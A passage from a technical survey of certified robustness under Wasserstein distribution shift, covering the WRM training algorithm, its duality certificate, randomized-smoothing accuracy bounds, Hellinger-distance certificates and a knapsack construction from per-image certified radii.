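For a linear loss, the whole calculation fits in a few lines. Let ℓ(z) = az + b, where z is a single number, and let the cost be squared distance. Moving an example by δ raises the loss by aδ and costs γδ². The best move is δ = a/(2γ), and it raises φ_γ above the ordinary loss by a²/(4γ). What remains is to choose the price:

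$$\min_{\gamma\ge 0}\left\{\gamma\rho+\frac{a^2}{4\gamma}\right\}=|a|\sqrt{\rho},\qquad\text{attained at }\gamma=\frac{|a|}{2\sqrt{\rho}}$$

With a = 3 and ρ = 4, the price is 0.75. Every example moves by 2 and the average loss rises by 6.

For an image, |a| becomes the length of the vector of slopes, one per pixel. DRO on a linear loss is therefore ordinary training with a penalty on the slope, and √ρ sets its strength. The general bound for losses of limited slope has the same form and is tight for linear models, as Chu (2026) notes in *Concave Certificates*.

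The transport cost must grow at least as fast as the loss, or the worst-case loss is infinite. Chu works through the example of a linear model with squared error. In a W1 ball of any positive radius, the adversary can make the average loss arbitrarily large by moving a tiny share of the mass very far away, because squared error grows faster than distance. In a W2 ball, the transport cost also grows with the square of the distance, so the worst-case loss is finite.

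### The WRM algorithm

WRM fixes the penalty γ in advance and does not control ρ directly. It minimises the average of φ_γ over the training set with respect to the parameters θ. When the transport cost is squared distance and labels cannot change, each update goes as follows.

1. Draw a training image x₀ with label y₀.
2. Starting from x₀, take gradient steps on the image (15 in the experiments) that increase ℓ(θ; x, y₀) − γ‖x − x₀‖².
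3. Take one gradient step on θ to reduce the ordinary loss at the perturbed image, with the original label.

Each step pushes the image in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back towards x₀. The pull grows with the distance travelled, and the image stops where the two balance. Because there is no fixed limit on distance, an image can travel much further where the loss is steep than where it is flat, where it hardly moves.

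The third step treats the perturbed image as fixed, although it depends on θ. This is valid if the maximum is unique, because a small move away from the maximum has no first-order effect on the value. The gradient of φ_γ with respect to θ is therefore the gradient of the loss at the perturbed image.

After training, the developer can calculate the *achieved radius*, the average price-free cost of the perturbations:

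$$\hat\rho=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\|\hat x_i-x_i\|_2^2$$

A lower penalty on perturbations gives a larger achieved radius for the same network, but reaching a chosen ρ after retraining takes some trial and error. Sinha and colleagues report that WRM takes 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, about the same as other adversarial methods.

### Why the price has to be high

The second step of WRM works reliably only if the function it climbs has a single peak. Suppose the gradient of the loss changes by at most L, the *smoothness constant*, when the image moves by one unit. The loss can then curve upwards by at most L in any direction, and subtracting γ‖x − x₀‖² adds a downward curvature of 2γ. If 2γ exceeds L, the resulting function curves downwards everywhere. It is *strongly concave*, so it has one peak, and gradient ascent approaches that peak quickly from any starting point.

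Sinha and colleagues state the condition as γ > L, for costs at least as curved as half the squared distance. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026) point out in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training* that γ > L/2 is enough for the full squared distance.

Sinha and colleagues prove that, above the threshold, WRM converges to a point where the gradient of its objective is zero, at the same rate as ordinary stochastic gradient descent. The network at that point may not be the best possible one, and inaccuracy in the inner search adds an error that longer training does not remove. The guarantee is still stronger than any available at the time for standard adversarial training of neural networks, where the inner search might stop at a local maximum instead of the global one.

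This guarantee is limited to a small radius. If the gradient of the loss has length g at the original image, strong concavity implies that the image can move by at most g/(2γ − L). For example, with g = 1 and L = 10, the threshold is γ = 5, and at γ = 10 the image moves by at most 0.1. A larger radius requires a smaller penalty γ, because the worst-case curve flattens as ρ grows. Once the slope of the curve falls below L/2, the γ that gives the tightest bound is too small for the guarantee to hold.

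How restrictive this is depends on L, which is very hard to determine for a deep network. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues note that known upper bounds on a simpler quantity, the network's steepest slope, reach about a million for AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier, and that bounds on L tend to be worse. A price high enough to satisfy such a bound keeps the perturbed images so close to the originals that WRM reduces to ordinary training. They conclude that, in practice, any price low enough to give a strong adversary is well below L and makes the inner problem non-concave.

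The most common activation function, the ReLU, returns its input if positive and zero otherwise. Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero, so a network that uses it has no finite smoothness constant in general, and for some networks no penalty on perturbations is high enough. Sinha and colleagues also prove that finding the worst perturbation of a ReLU network is NP-hard, so no known algorithm solves every case in reasonable time. The proof concerns perturbations confined to a box, with separate lower and upper limits for each pixel. It shows that the problem is hard for some networks but leaves open how hard it is for a typical one.

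Their remedy is to replace the ReLU with a smooth activation such as the exponential linear unit (ELU), which equals x for positive inputs and eˣ − 1 for negative ones, so its slope is continuous at zero. Averaging the network over random noise also gives a smooth function.

### The certificate

The easy half of the duality theorem gives an upper bound on the worst-case loss. For any trained network, any price γ and any radius ρ,

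$$\sup_{Q:\,W_c(\hat P,Q)\le\rho}\mathbb{E}_Q[\ell(\theta;z)]\;\le\;\gamma\rho+\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\varphi_\gamma(\theta;z_i)$$

where P̂ is the sample z₁, …, z_n. To extend the bound from the training sample to the distribution that produced it, Sinha and colleagues add a statistical error term that shrinks as 1/√n.

For a fixed penalty γ, the bound is a straight line in ρ that touches the true worst-case curve at the achieved radius ρ̂. Moving every example to its perturbed position gives a distribution at Wasserstein distance exactly ρ̂ from the original, so it lies in the ball of that radius. The bound at ρ̂ adds γρ̂ to the average of φ_γ, which already has γρ̂ subtracted, so the bound equals the average loss at the perturbed positions. This distribution therefore attains the bound, and no smaller bound could be correct at ρ̂.

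The linear loss shows how quickly the bound loosens away from the achieved radius. With a = 3 and γ = 0.75, that radius is 4. The certified increase in loss is 0.75ρ + 3, while the true worst-case increase is 3√ρ.

| ρ | Certified increase | True worst-case increase |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00 | 0 |
| 1 | 3.75 | 3.00 |
| 4 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| 9 | 9.75 | 9.00 |

The certificate can use a different penalty γ from the one used in training. A developer can recompute φ_γ at several values of γ and keep the lowest bound at each radius, as long as every value stays above the concavity threshold.

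Below the threshold, the certificate can be wrong because the attack is part of its calculation. Gradient ascent may stop at a local maximum below the global one and return too low a value for φ_γ, so the supposed upper bound may fall below the true worst case. By contrast, a SmoothAdv model's certificate remains valid even if the attack is weak. Above the threshold, if the gradient of the inner objective has length h when the search stops, the value is too low by at most h²/(2(2γ − L)), and the developer can add that amount to the bound.

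Sinha and colleagues concede that the statistical error term, which grows with the complexity of the network, may be too large for security-critical use. They therefore also give a bound that replaces the training sample with a labelled test set. This bound has no error term, but it covers only distributions close to that test set. It also limits the average loss when each test image can move to its worst point at a transport cost of up to ρ, because moving the images this way produces a distribution inside the ball.

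Chu compares two other ways to bound the worst-case loss. The first uses the loss's steepest slope and is always valid but often far too high. The second uses the average slope at the data points, which is accurate only as the radius approaches zero and is not a true upper bound. Chu instead writes the largest rise in loss within distance t of any example as a function of t (or of t² for a W2 ball), then takes the smallest concave function that lies above it. This works for losses that have no smoothness constant, or even no gradient. The exact rise is usually intractable to compute for a deep network, so Chu uses a looser bound built up layer by layer.

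### Experiments on rings and handwritten digits

Sinha and colleagues first trained very small networks on points in the plane. The points come from a standard Gaussian, and their class depends on whether they lie more than √2 from the origin. They removed all points between about 1.09 and 1.84 from the origin, leaving a wide empty ring between an inner disc of one class and an outer region of the other. About 70% of the remaining points belong to the inner class, so the adversary can do more damage by pushing inner points outwards, and a robust classifier should place its boundary towards the outer edge of the ring.

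WRM with γ = 2 moved the boundary further outward than either ordinary training or the fast gradient method, an attack that takes a single step of fixed length. With ELU activations, this γ makes the inner problem strongly concave over the training data, and the boundary was close to a circle. With ReLUs it was lopsided, which fits the theory, but pictures of one small network are only an illustration.

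The second experiment trained a convolutional network with ELU activations on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images. The penalty weight on perturbations was 0.04 times the average length of an image vector, or about 0.37. Sinha and colleagues compared WRM with ordinary training and three kinds of adversarial training, whose attack radius they set to √ρ̂ so that all four robust methods trained at a similar strength. Every method reached at least 99% accuracy on unaltered test images, so robust training at this radius barely reduced accuracy. Under projected gradient attacks, WRM made the fewest errors, whether the attack limited the Euclidean length of the change or the largest change to any pixel.

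WRM's network also had much smaller gradients near the test images than the other networks did. When Sinha and colleagues lowered the penalty on perturbations until each network misclassified a digit, the altered images that WRM's network misclassified tended to look like the digit it predicted.

On both data sets, they plotted the certificate against the worst-case loss they could find on test data. They could not compute this loss for a chosen radius, so they attacked the test set with a series of perturbation penalties and recorded the radius and loss for each. The certificate stayed above the measured loss and came very close to it around the achieved radius. The plots show that the duality calculation is accurate and that training and test losses behave alike, but they do not show a useful guarantee for the underlying distribution, because the plotted certificate omits the statistical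 error term.

Another gap is that on MNIST the inner problem was strongly concave for only 98% of the training images, so gradient ascent may have missed the maximum for the other 2%. Sinha and colleagues suggest checking concavity by calculating the loss's second derivatives at each training image, which they describe as approximate. This measures curvature only at the image itself, but the proof requires concavity everywhere the search might go.

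A third experiment changed the environment instead of the data. An agent learned to balance a pole on a cart, with WRM's perturbations applied to the states it reached in training. With a heavier pole, it kept the pole up for 334 steps on average, compared with 150 for an agent trained normally. With a shorter pole, the averages were 400 and 245, and with stronger gravity, they were 399 and 190. In the original environment, both agents lasted at least 399 of the 400 steps allowed. No certificate covers these changes, but they are closer to a real distribution shift than a gradient attack is.

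### Larger attack budgets

Sinha and colleagues strengthened the adversary on MNIST by halving the penalty on perturbations during training. The inner problem then stopped being strongly concave for more than 10% of the images, and the differences between WRM and its rivals became less clear. They also compared WRM with methods trained to resist perturbations that change each pixel by a limited amount. When all the methods trained with a large perturbation budget, WRM was still better on unaltered images and against imperceptible attacks, but it did worse against large attacks, especially the kind its rivals had trained on. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that WRM is a heuristic in this range, like the methods it competes with.

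Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues identify one reason why the inner search performs poorly when the penalty on perturbations is low. WRM perturbs each image separately, so two images can end up at destinations that would require less total movement if they were swapped. In their two-dimensional example, gradient ascent moves one point from (−1, 1) to (2.17, 1.98) and another from (1, −1) to (−3.96, −2.00). The squared distances add up to 36.6, but swapping the destinations produces the same distribution with a total of 28.0. The adversary could have used the extra 8.6 of its budget to increase the loss further. They prove that the best adversary never wastes transport in this way, even when the loss is not concave.

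They propose two improvements. *Multi-start particle ascent* lets each image in a batch switch to any destination found for another image, if that gives a higher loss after subtracting the penalty for the move, and then continues the ascent from there. The second method trains a separate network to produce the perturbations, and its design rules out wasteful swaps. On CIFAR-10, they test the resulting classifiers with AutoAttack, a standard suite of strong attacks, limited to changes of Euclidean length 0.5.

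| Training method | Accuracy on unaltered images (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) | Reported runtime (s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.1 | 0.2 | not given |
| WRM-style separate ascent | 90.1 | 48.9 | 1,320 |
| Standard adversarial training | 90.1 | 50.3 | 659 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.4 | 54.5 | 3,612 |
| Perturbation network | 91.4 | 57.7 | 4,037 |

When the penalty on perturbations is low enough to matter on CIFAR-10, separate ascent is slightly worse than standard adversarial training and takes twice as long. The better search recovers the advantage but takes roughly three times as long as separate ascent. These figures are not certificates, and they do not measure accuracy over a W2 ball because the attack limits each image separately. Multi-start ascent provably finds a nearly optimal adversary as the batch grows, whatever the penalty, but the proof does not bound the error for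 a batch of practical size.

### A bound on loss and what it implies for accuracy

WRM's certificate limits the average loss, but users usually want to know the accuracy. With cross-entropy, a limit on the loss also gives a lower bound on accuracy. A classifier that mislabels an input gives the true label a probability of at most one half, so the loss on that input is at least log 2, or about 0.69. If the certified worst-case loss is 0.2, at most 0.2/0.69 = 29% of inputs can be mislabeled, so accuracy is at least 71%. A certified loss of 0.69 or more gives no guarantee about accuracy.

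This conversion is loose because the adversary in the certificate can also raise the loss by making errors more confident, which doesn't reduce accuracy. A lower certified loss also doesn't mean a more accurate classifier. With ten classes, a network that gives the true label a probability of 0.15 and every other label less than that is right, with a loss of 1.90. A network that gives the true label 0.45 and a wrong label 0.50 is wrong, but its loss is only 0.80.

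Le, Dao and colleagues (2025) prove in *Wasserstein Robust Classification Error* that such reversals can be extreme. At any positive radius, there are data and two specially constructed classifiers for which the one with a worst-case error rate near 100% has a lower worst-case cross-entropy than the one that makes no errors anywhere in the ball. They also prove that the only losses that always rank classifiers by worst-case accuracy are rescaled versions of the zero-one loss, with an optional constant for each label. They found a milder reversal among ordinary CIFAR-10 networks. When they attacked the test set, one of eight networks had both higher accuracy and higher cross-entropy than the network they compared it with, under each of W1, W2 and W∞.

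The duality theorem applies to the zero-one loss, as in the four-point example. But φ_γ then depends on the distance from each image to the nearest misclassified one, and there is no gradient to follow because the loss is flat on either side of the boundary. Le and colleagues estimate these distances by searching for nearby errors, then divide the budget among the errors they find. They tested one CIFAR-10 network with 84.6% accuracy on unaltered images, using a radius of 8/255 and measuring each image's change at its most altered pixel. Accuracy was 55.5% under the strongest W∞ attack they tried and 25.2% under the strongest W2 attack. Like all attack results, these figures are only upper limits on worst-case accuracy, and a certificate would need a lower limit on each image's distance to the nearest misclassified one.

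## Certifying accuracy on shifted distributions, and what training can change in the bound

WRM's certificate is difficult to use for measuring a deep network's accuracy on shifted data. It needs a smoothness constant that is very hard to determine for such a network, and it bounds the loss, which converts only loosely into accuracy. *Provable Robustness against Wasserstein Distribution Shifts via Input Randomization* (Kumar, Levine et al., 2023) avoids both problems by adding random noise to every input at prediction time and bounding accuracy directly. Its guarantee holds for any base model, however it was trained, but this generality limits how training can improve the guarantee.

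### The theorem and its proof

Let h̄(x, y) be the probability that the base model gives the correct label y to a noisy copy of x, and let A₀ be the average of h̄ over the original distribution P. For every distribution Q within W1 distance ρ of P,

$$\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}[\bar h(x,y)]-A_0\,\big|\;\le\;\psi(\rho)$$

With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ,

$$\psi(\rho)=\operatorname{erf}\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sqrt2\,\sigma}\right)=2\,\Phi\!\left(\frac{\rho}{2\sigma}\right)-1$$

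where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, the inverse of the Φ⁻¹ in Cohen's formula. If σ = 0.5 and A₀ = 65%, accuracy is at least 57% at ρ = 0.1 and at least 45% at ρ = 0.25.

The proof starts with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, that share a label and are a distance d apart. The probability of any event, including a correct answer, differs between their noisy copies by at most the total variation between the copies' distributions. With Gaussian noise, the probability differs most for the event that a copy lands closer to x₁ than to x₂. This event has probability Φ(d/2σ) for copies of x₁ and 1 − Φ(d/2σ) for copies of x₂, so the total variation is 2Φ(d/2σ) − 1, which is ψ(d). Total variation is useful here because the Gaussian distributions around any two inputs always overlap, although it is a poor measure of the shift between two sets of images.

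The next step uses an optimal transport plan from P to Q, whose average cost is at most ρ. Changing a label has infinite cost, so the plan cannot change the label of any positive share of the mass, and the first step applies to every pair of inputs it connects. The difference in accuracy between P and Q is therefore at most the average of ψ(d) over the plan.

What remains is to replace the average of ψ(d) by ψ of the average distance. This is valid because ψ is concave: it is steepest at zero and flattens as the distance grows. With σ = 0.5, moving every image by 0.5 can lower accuracy by at most 38.3 points. Moving half of the images by 1.0 has the same average cost but can lower it by at most 34.1 points. Concentrating the budget on a few images therefore never beats the bound for an even spread. (One sentence in the conference paper calls ψ convex, which is a slip.)

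Without noise, the argument gives no useful bound, because two inputs on opposite sides of a decision boundary can be arbitrarily close together and still get different predictions. The adversary in the four-point example exploited this.

### A prediction from one noisy copy

The certificate applies to a classifier that draws a single noisy copy of the input and returns the base model's label for that copy. The theorem does not cover Cohen and colleagues' smoothed classifier, which returns the majority label over many noisy copies.

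Majority-vote accuracy and single-copy accuracy can differ greatly. Suppose there are two classes, σ = 0.5, and the base model labels 51% of the noisy copies of every image correctly. The majority vote is then always right, while a single copy is right 51% of the time. If the images lie beside a flat boundary, moving each one by 0.025 across it reduces that share to 49%. Single-copy accuracy falls by 2 points, exactly as much as the theorem allows, but majority-vote accuracy falls from 100% to zero.

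A₀ is therefore the average share of noisy copies that the model labels correctly. An image with 60% correct votes contributes 0.6 to A₀, although a majority vote would count it as fully correct. The same image may also get different labels on different occasions, but each prediction takes one pass through the network instead of thousands.

Certification also takes little compute. The developer draws labelled images, adds noise once to each, counts how many the model classifies correctly, and computes a lower confidence bound on A₀ that is wrong at most 0.1% of the time. For example, 75,000 correct answers out of 100,000 give a bound of 74.6%. Subtracting ψ(ρ) from this bound gives the whole certified accuracy curve. Kumar and colleagues used 100,000 samples per model, roughly the number that Cohen's method needs for a single image, and certification took about 25 seconds per model.

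The confidence bound assumes independent draws, but CIFAR-10 contains only 60,000 images, so some must have appeared more than once among the 100,000 samples. The effect is small, since using only one noisy copy of each of the 10,000 test images would raise the allowance for sampling error at 87% accuracy from a third of a percentage point to about one point.

### Experiments in colour space and pixel space

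The noise can be added to the parameters of a transformation instead of to the pixels. To certify against colour shifts, Kumar and colleagues apply a random colour shift to each image, drawing its three exponents, one per colour channel, from a Gaussian. The proof still works because two colour shifts in a row are equivalent to one shift with the exponents added. Randomising a shifted image is therefore the same as randomising the original with noise centred on the shift instead of on zero. The total variation distance between the noisy copies of the two images is then at most the distance between the two three-dimensional Gaussians from which the exponents are drawn. Here σ and ρ measure exponents instead of pixel intensities.

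They trained 110-layer residual networks on CIFAR-10 images with random transformations of various strengths, then certified each network with several strengths of smoothing noise. For their main comparison with undefended networks they used these settings:

| Shift | Noise in training | Noise at prediction | ψ(ρ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour | Gaussian, σ = 0.8 | Gaussian, σ = 10 | erf(ρ/(2√2σ)) |
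| Hue | rotation of up to 180° | rotation of up to 180° | 0 |
| Brightness and saturation | 8 | uniform exponents from 0 to 12 | ρ/12, up to 1 |

The colour noise was more than twelve times as strong at prediction (σ = 10) as in training (σ = 0.8). For a shift that doubles the red and halves the green in every image, ρ is at most √2, and the bound subtracts 5.6 points from A₀ at σ = 10, compared with 62 at σ = 0.8. At σ = 10, the exponents of any two channels typically differ by 9 or 10, a factor of several hundred, so after rescaling the network often receives something close to a single-channel image. A classifier can still work at this noise level because the shapes in the picture remain intact.

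For hue shifts, the bound has no subtracted term. A hue shift rotates every colour by the same angle around the colour wheel. If the classifier first rotates the hue by a random angle from the full circle, the noisy copies of the original and shifted images have exactly the same distribution. Certified accuracy is therefore the same at every distance, and was 87.9% for the network trained with full random rotations.

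The same method works for colour shifts. Picking one channel at random, scaling it to full brightness and setting the other two to zero removes the shift completely, which gave a constant certified accuracy of 87.1%. The certified shift radius is therefore infinite for any accuracy floor up to 87.1%, and no radius exists for a higher floor. In both cases, certified accuracy mostly increased with the amount of training noise, which could help only by raising A₀.

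Kumar and colleagues compared the certified accuracy with the accuracy of undefended networks measured on randomly shifted test images. The certified accuracy was often higher than the measured accuracy of a network trained without noise. For small shifts it was also reasonably close to the measured accuracy of the noise-trained network run without randomisation, and for hue the two were almost equal. This comparison favours the undefended networks, because a worst-case shift of the same size could have lowered their accuracy further. Kumar and colleagues saw similar trends on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers.

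In pixel space they used the Gaussian-trained CIFAR-10 networks that Cohen and colleagues had released, with the same σ for training and prediction. They also attacked an undefended network with a method suited to a W1 ball, which finds the smallest successful change to each image and leaves the image alone if that change exceeds a threshold. Under this attack, the undefended network's accuracy fell well below the certified accuracy of the smoothed networks.

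Undefended networks are easy to attack, so they also attacked the smoothed networks. For each image, the attack tried 16 sizes from 1/8 to 2 and kept the largest whose increase in error per unit of distance exceeded a threshold. This threshold works much like the dual variable in WRM. They also tried both orders of averaging and taking the logarithm in the attacker's loss, the choice that distinguishes SmoothAdv from the earlier attack by Cohen and colleagues. The order made very little difference here because the attack targets accuracy on single noisy copies.

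The theorem limits both rises and falls in accuracy, so it also applies to training data that someone has deliberately spoiled. The images in "unlearnable" data sets are slightly altered so that a network seems to train and validate well but then fails on clean images. If the alterations have an average length of at most ρ, a smoothed network's accuracy on clean images can be at most ψ(ρ) below its accuracy on the altered validation set. With σ = 0.4, Kumar and colleagues found similar accuracy on the two sets even for large alterations, but overall accuracy was substantially reduced. They had to modify the original attack because the guarantee holds only if the attacker alters each image independently, with a fixed model.

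### What training can change

ψ depends only on the noise and the distance. No property of the base model appears in it. For a given σ, the certified accuracy curve has a fixed shape, and training can only move it up or down by changing A₀. Two networks with the same A₀ and the same σ receive identical certificates, even if the true worst-case accuracy of one is far higher. Worst-case training that improves the true worst case but lowers A₀ makes this certificate worse at every radius.

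Solving A₀ − ψ(ρ) = a for ρ gives the certified shift radius at an accuracy floor a:

$$\rho = 2\sqrt{2}\,\sigma\,\operatorname{erf}^{-1}(A_0-a)$$

When A₀ is not far above the floor a, the radius is close to 2.5σ(A₀ − a), so it grows with both the noise σ and the margin above the floor. Training can enlarge it by raising A₀ at the same σ, or by making the network accurate enough under heavier noise that a larger σ can be used.

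Suppose two models operate in pixel space, one with noise σ = 0.25 and A₀ = 75%, and the other with σ = 0.5 and A₀ = 65%.

| Accuracy floor | Radius with σ = 0.25, A₀ = 75% | Radius with σ = 0.5, A₀ = 65% |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.031 | none |
| 60% | 0.095 | 0.063 |
| 50% | 0.159 | 0.189 |
| 40% | 0.227 | 0.319 |

The curves cross at ρ ≈ 0.128, where both models have a certified accuracy of about 55%. Doubling the noise increases the certified radius only if it reduces the margin by less than about half. At a floor of 50%, the margin shrinks from 25 points to 15 and the radius grows, but at a floor of 60%, the margin shrinks from 15 points to 5 and the radius falls by a third.

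These gains are modest, since an extra point of A₀ adds only about 0.0125 to the radius at σ = 0.5. They are also limited because A₀ cannot exceed 100%. At a floor of 50%, training cannot raise the certified radius above 0.34 with σ = 0.25 or above 0.67 with σ = 0.5, so a larger radius requires more noise.

Putting a denoiser in front of the classifier is one way to tolerate more noise, and the theorem still applies because it treats the two together as the base model. Hedayatnia and colleagues' fine-tuning method, which trains the classifier on the noise that the denoiser estimates least accurately, should help further. But they report certified accuracy for majority votes, while A₀ is the accuracy of a single copy, so their results do not show how much the method would improve this certificate.

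### Bounds that depend on the model

Training can change the slope of the curve only if the certificate measures how sensitive the particular model is. The simplest measure is the Lipschitz constant L, which limits the loss's slope and gives the bound Lρ. Kumar's certificate resembles this bound, but its L comes from the noise. ψ(ρ) is at most 0.4ρ/σ, which has a slope of 0.8 when σ = 0.5.

*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* instead takes L from the network's weights, or from a verification method that tracks the range of possible outputs layer by layer. Training that keeps L small therefore flattens the certified curve directly. However, as Kumar and colleagues point out, L becomes extremely large for deep networks, which makes the bound useless at any radius that matters.

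Chu's concave bound is tighter than the Lipschitz bound and contains it as a special case. It depends on the largest rise in loss that moving any input a given distance can cause. For the four-point classifier with the zero-one loss, the nearest input lies 1 from the boundary, so this rise is 0 for distances below 1 and 1 from there on. The smallest concave function above it is a line that reaches 1 at ρ = 1. The certified error is therefore 50% at ρ = 0.5 and 100% at ρ = 1, while the exact worst-case errors are 33% and 50%.

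For the zero-one loss in a W1 ball, the upper bound depends only on the distance from the boundary to the nearest correctly classified input, so it is the same loose result that came from knowing only that distance. Training could double the margin of every other image without improving the bound. A real data set usually has a few images very close to the boundary, and one of them is enough to make the bound too loose to be useful.

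Chu also gives a lower bound on the worst-case error, and this one does use every input, because it comes from an adversary that allots the same budget to each. For the four-point classifier, the lower bound is 21% at ρ = 0.5 and 42% at ρ = 1. A classifier is certain to meet a given error limit if the upper bound is below the limit, and certain to fail if the lower bound is above it.

For deep networks, Chu's looser bound combines limits for the individual layers. If distance is measured as the largest change to any coordinate, a move of size t changes the output of a sigmoid activation s by at most s(t/2) − s(−t/2). Kumar's ψ has the same form, Φ(ρ/2σ) − Φ(−ρ/2σ). For a move of size 10, the sigmoid's limit is 0.99, whereas the Lipschitz bound is 2.5, even though a sigmoid's output can never change by more than 1. Normalisation layers and attention also get tighter limits. Linear layers,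 ReLUs and cross-entropy do not, so a network built from only these three gets just the Lipschitz bound.

Bai and colleagues use gradients at the data points, which are easy to compute and respond to training. Let A be the ordinary accuracy, ℓ_w and ℓ_c the average losses on misclassified and correctly classified images, and G the root-mean-square length of the loss gradient. For a W2 ball, their estimate of the worst-case accuracy amounts to

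$$A_\rho \;\approx\; A-\frac{\rho\,G}{\ell_w-\ell_c}$$

An adversary limited to a small radius ρ can raise the average loss by about ρG. Turning a typical correctly classified image into a typical misclassified one raises its loss by ℓ_w − ℓ_c, so accuracy falls by about ρG/(ℓ_w − ℓ_c). With G = 0.8 and ℓ_w − ℓ_c = 1.6, a radius of 0.1 lowers accuracy by about 5 points. Training can reduce this estimated drop by shrinking the gradients, which lowers G, or by widening the gap between the two losses.

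The bound that Bai and colleagues call certified does not guarantee accuracy at any particular radius ρ. Their theorem includes an error term that becomes negligible compared with ρ as ρ approaches zero, but it does not limit the size of that term at a given ρ. They also assume that the typical correct image and the typical misclassified image hardly change under attack, which means that small attacks rarely succeed. A real adversary can move images just past the decision boundary, where the loss is lower than on a typical error, and so cause more errors than the formula allows for.

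In experiments by Bai and colleagues, the supposed lower bound for some RobustBench networks was higher than their accuracy under attack when every image could change by up to 8/255 per pixel. A true lower bound cannot exceed that accuracy. Bai and colleagues acknowledge that the results hold only for small attacks and warn against using them for larger ones. The formula is still useful as a quick estimate, since it took between 0.2 and 1.5 seconds for a batch of 100 images, compared with 175 to 2,369 seconds for AutoAttack.

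### A certificate for overlapping distributions

Weber, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Certifying Out-of-Domain Generalization for Blackbox Functions*, get a guarantee for any classifier without adding noise, by measuring the shift with the Hellinger distance. For distributions over a list of outcomes, this distance is

$$H(P,Q)=\sqrt{\tfrac12\sum_i\big(\sqrt{p_i}-\sqrt{q_i}\big)^2}$$

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that do not overlap. If a classifier has error rate e on P, its error rate on any Q within distance H is at most

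$$\Big(\sqrt{e}\,(1-H^2)+\sqrt{1-e}\,\sqrt{1-(1-H^2)^2}\Big)^2$$

provided that H² is at most 1 − √e.

The bound covers changes in class proportions, which Kumar's certificate excludes. In the earlier example of two hospitals, one patient in ten is ill at the first and one in five at the second. If scans of ill patients have the same distribution at both hospitals, and so do scans of healthy patients, the Hellinger distance between the two hospitals' data is 0.10. A classifier with 90% accuracy at the first hospital is then guaranteed at least 80% at the second. A classifier that calls everyone healthy has exactly these two accuracies, so nobody could prove a better bound from the accuracy and the distance alone.

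The error rate on P is the only term in the formula that depends on the network, so training can improve this certificate only by raising accuracy on P. The method needs no access to the network's internals, and Weber and colleagues applied it to an ImageNet classifier and to language models. They also compared it with WRM's certificate and a Lipschitz bound on synthetic Gaussian data, where they shifted every input by the same vector so that they could convert between Wasserstein and Hellinger distances. WRM's certificate quickly became useless as the shift grew, and both Wasserstein certificates loosened as the networks became wider or deeper, while the Hellinger certificate hardly changed. Gaussian distributions still overlap after such a shift, but the distributions of photographs from an old camera and a new one may not overlap at all. The Hellinger distance is then 1 and the certificate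 gives no guarantee, even if the visible difference is slight.

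## Where the parallel is exact: from per-point radii to a distributional certificate

The certificate of Kumar and colleagues ignores how far each image lies from a decision boundary, and Chu's upper bound for the zero-one loss depends only on the nearest image. For a smoothed classifier, CERTIFY returns a radius for every test image, and sorting those radii gives a W1 certificate that can use all of them. Most of the derivation is already published. Ho-Nguyen and Wright (2020), in *Adversarial Classification via Distributional Robustness with Wasserstein Ambiguity*, proved the version for exact distances to misclassification, and replacing those distances with certified radii gives a guarantee for a smoothed network.

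### Sorting the radii

Take n test images, each with probability 1/n. Let d_i be the distance from image i to the nearest input that the classifier would get wrong if it had the same label, with d_i = 0 if the classifier already gets image i wrong. Probability mass from image i becomes an error only after travelling at least d_i. If the adversary turns an amount v_i of that mass into errors, the worst error rate in a W1 ball of radius ρ is

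$$\max_{v}\ \sum_{i=1}^n v_i \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^n d_i v_i\le\rho,\qquad 0\le v_i\le \tfrac1n$$

Ho-Nguyen and Wright recognise this as a fractional knapsack problem, in which one fills a bag of limited capacity with goods that can be cut into pieces. All mass is worth the same to the adversary, so the best strategy is to start with the errors that use the least budget. Images that are already misclassified use none. The adversary then moves the correctly classified image with the smallest distance, then the next, until the budget runs out, usually partway through an image's mass.

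Nobody can compute d_i for a deep network, but the certified radius R_i is a lower bound on it, because the smoothed classifier's prediction stays the same at every input closer than R_i. Replacing d_i with R_i therefore never overstates how far the adversary must move an input to cause an error. The adversary in the calculation can cause at least as many errors as a real one with the same budget, so the resulting error rate is an upper bound, and one minus that rate is the certified accuracy. The attack by Le and colleagues allocates the budget in the same way but has no lower bound on the distance.

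Suppose a smoothed classifier with σ = 0.25 gets one of five images wrong and has certified radii of 0.15, 0.35, 0.60 and 0.90 on the others. Each image carries 20% of the mass, so flipping the one with radius 0.15 uses 0.2 × 0.15 = 0.03 of the budget. Flipping the next three uses 0.07, 0.12 and 0.18. Certified accuracy is therefore 80% at ρ = 0, 60% at 0.03, 40% at 0.10, 20% at 0.22 and zero at 0.40, and it falls linearly between these points. At a floor of 50%, the certified shift radius is 0.065. A bound based only on the smallest positive radius would reach zero at 0.12.

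The curve is steepest at the start. The first 0.01 of budget lowers accuracy by 6.7 points, compared with 1.1 points for 0.01 used on the last image. When the budget is too small to finish flipping even the nearest image, Ho-Nguyen and Wright prove that the best classifier is the one that makes the fewest mistakes and, among those, keeps the nearest correct image as far as possible from the decision boundary. With 10,000 images and a smallest distance of 0.1, this applies only to budgets below 0.00001, so it has little practical importance.

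For larger budgets they show that the right quantity to maximise is the *conditional value-at-risk* of the distance, which is its average over a chosen share of the images with the smallest distances. In terms of certified radii and an accuracy floor a, their result becomes

$$\rho(a)=(1-a)\times\big(\text{mean radius of the share } 1-a \text{ of images with the smallest radii}\big)$$

At a floor of 50%, the share is the bottom half of the five images: the misclassified one, the one at 0.15 and half of the one at 0.35. Its mean radius is 0.13, and half of that is 0.065, as before. Training for 50% accuracy over the widest W1 range therefore means raising the average radius of the worse half of the images. The radii in the better half don't affect this range as long as they remain at least as large as those in the worse half.

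### SmoothAdv and the W∞ ball

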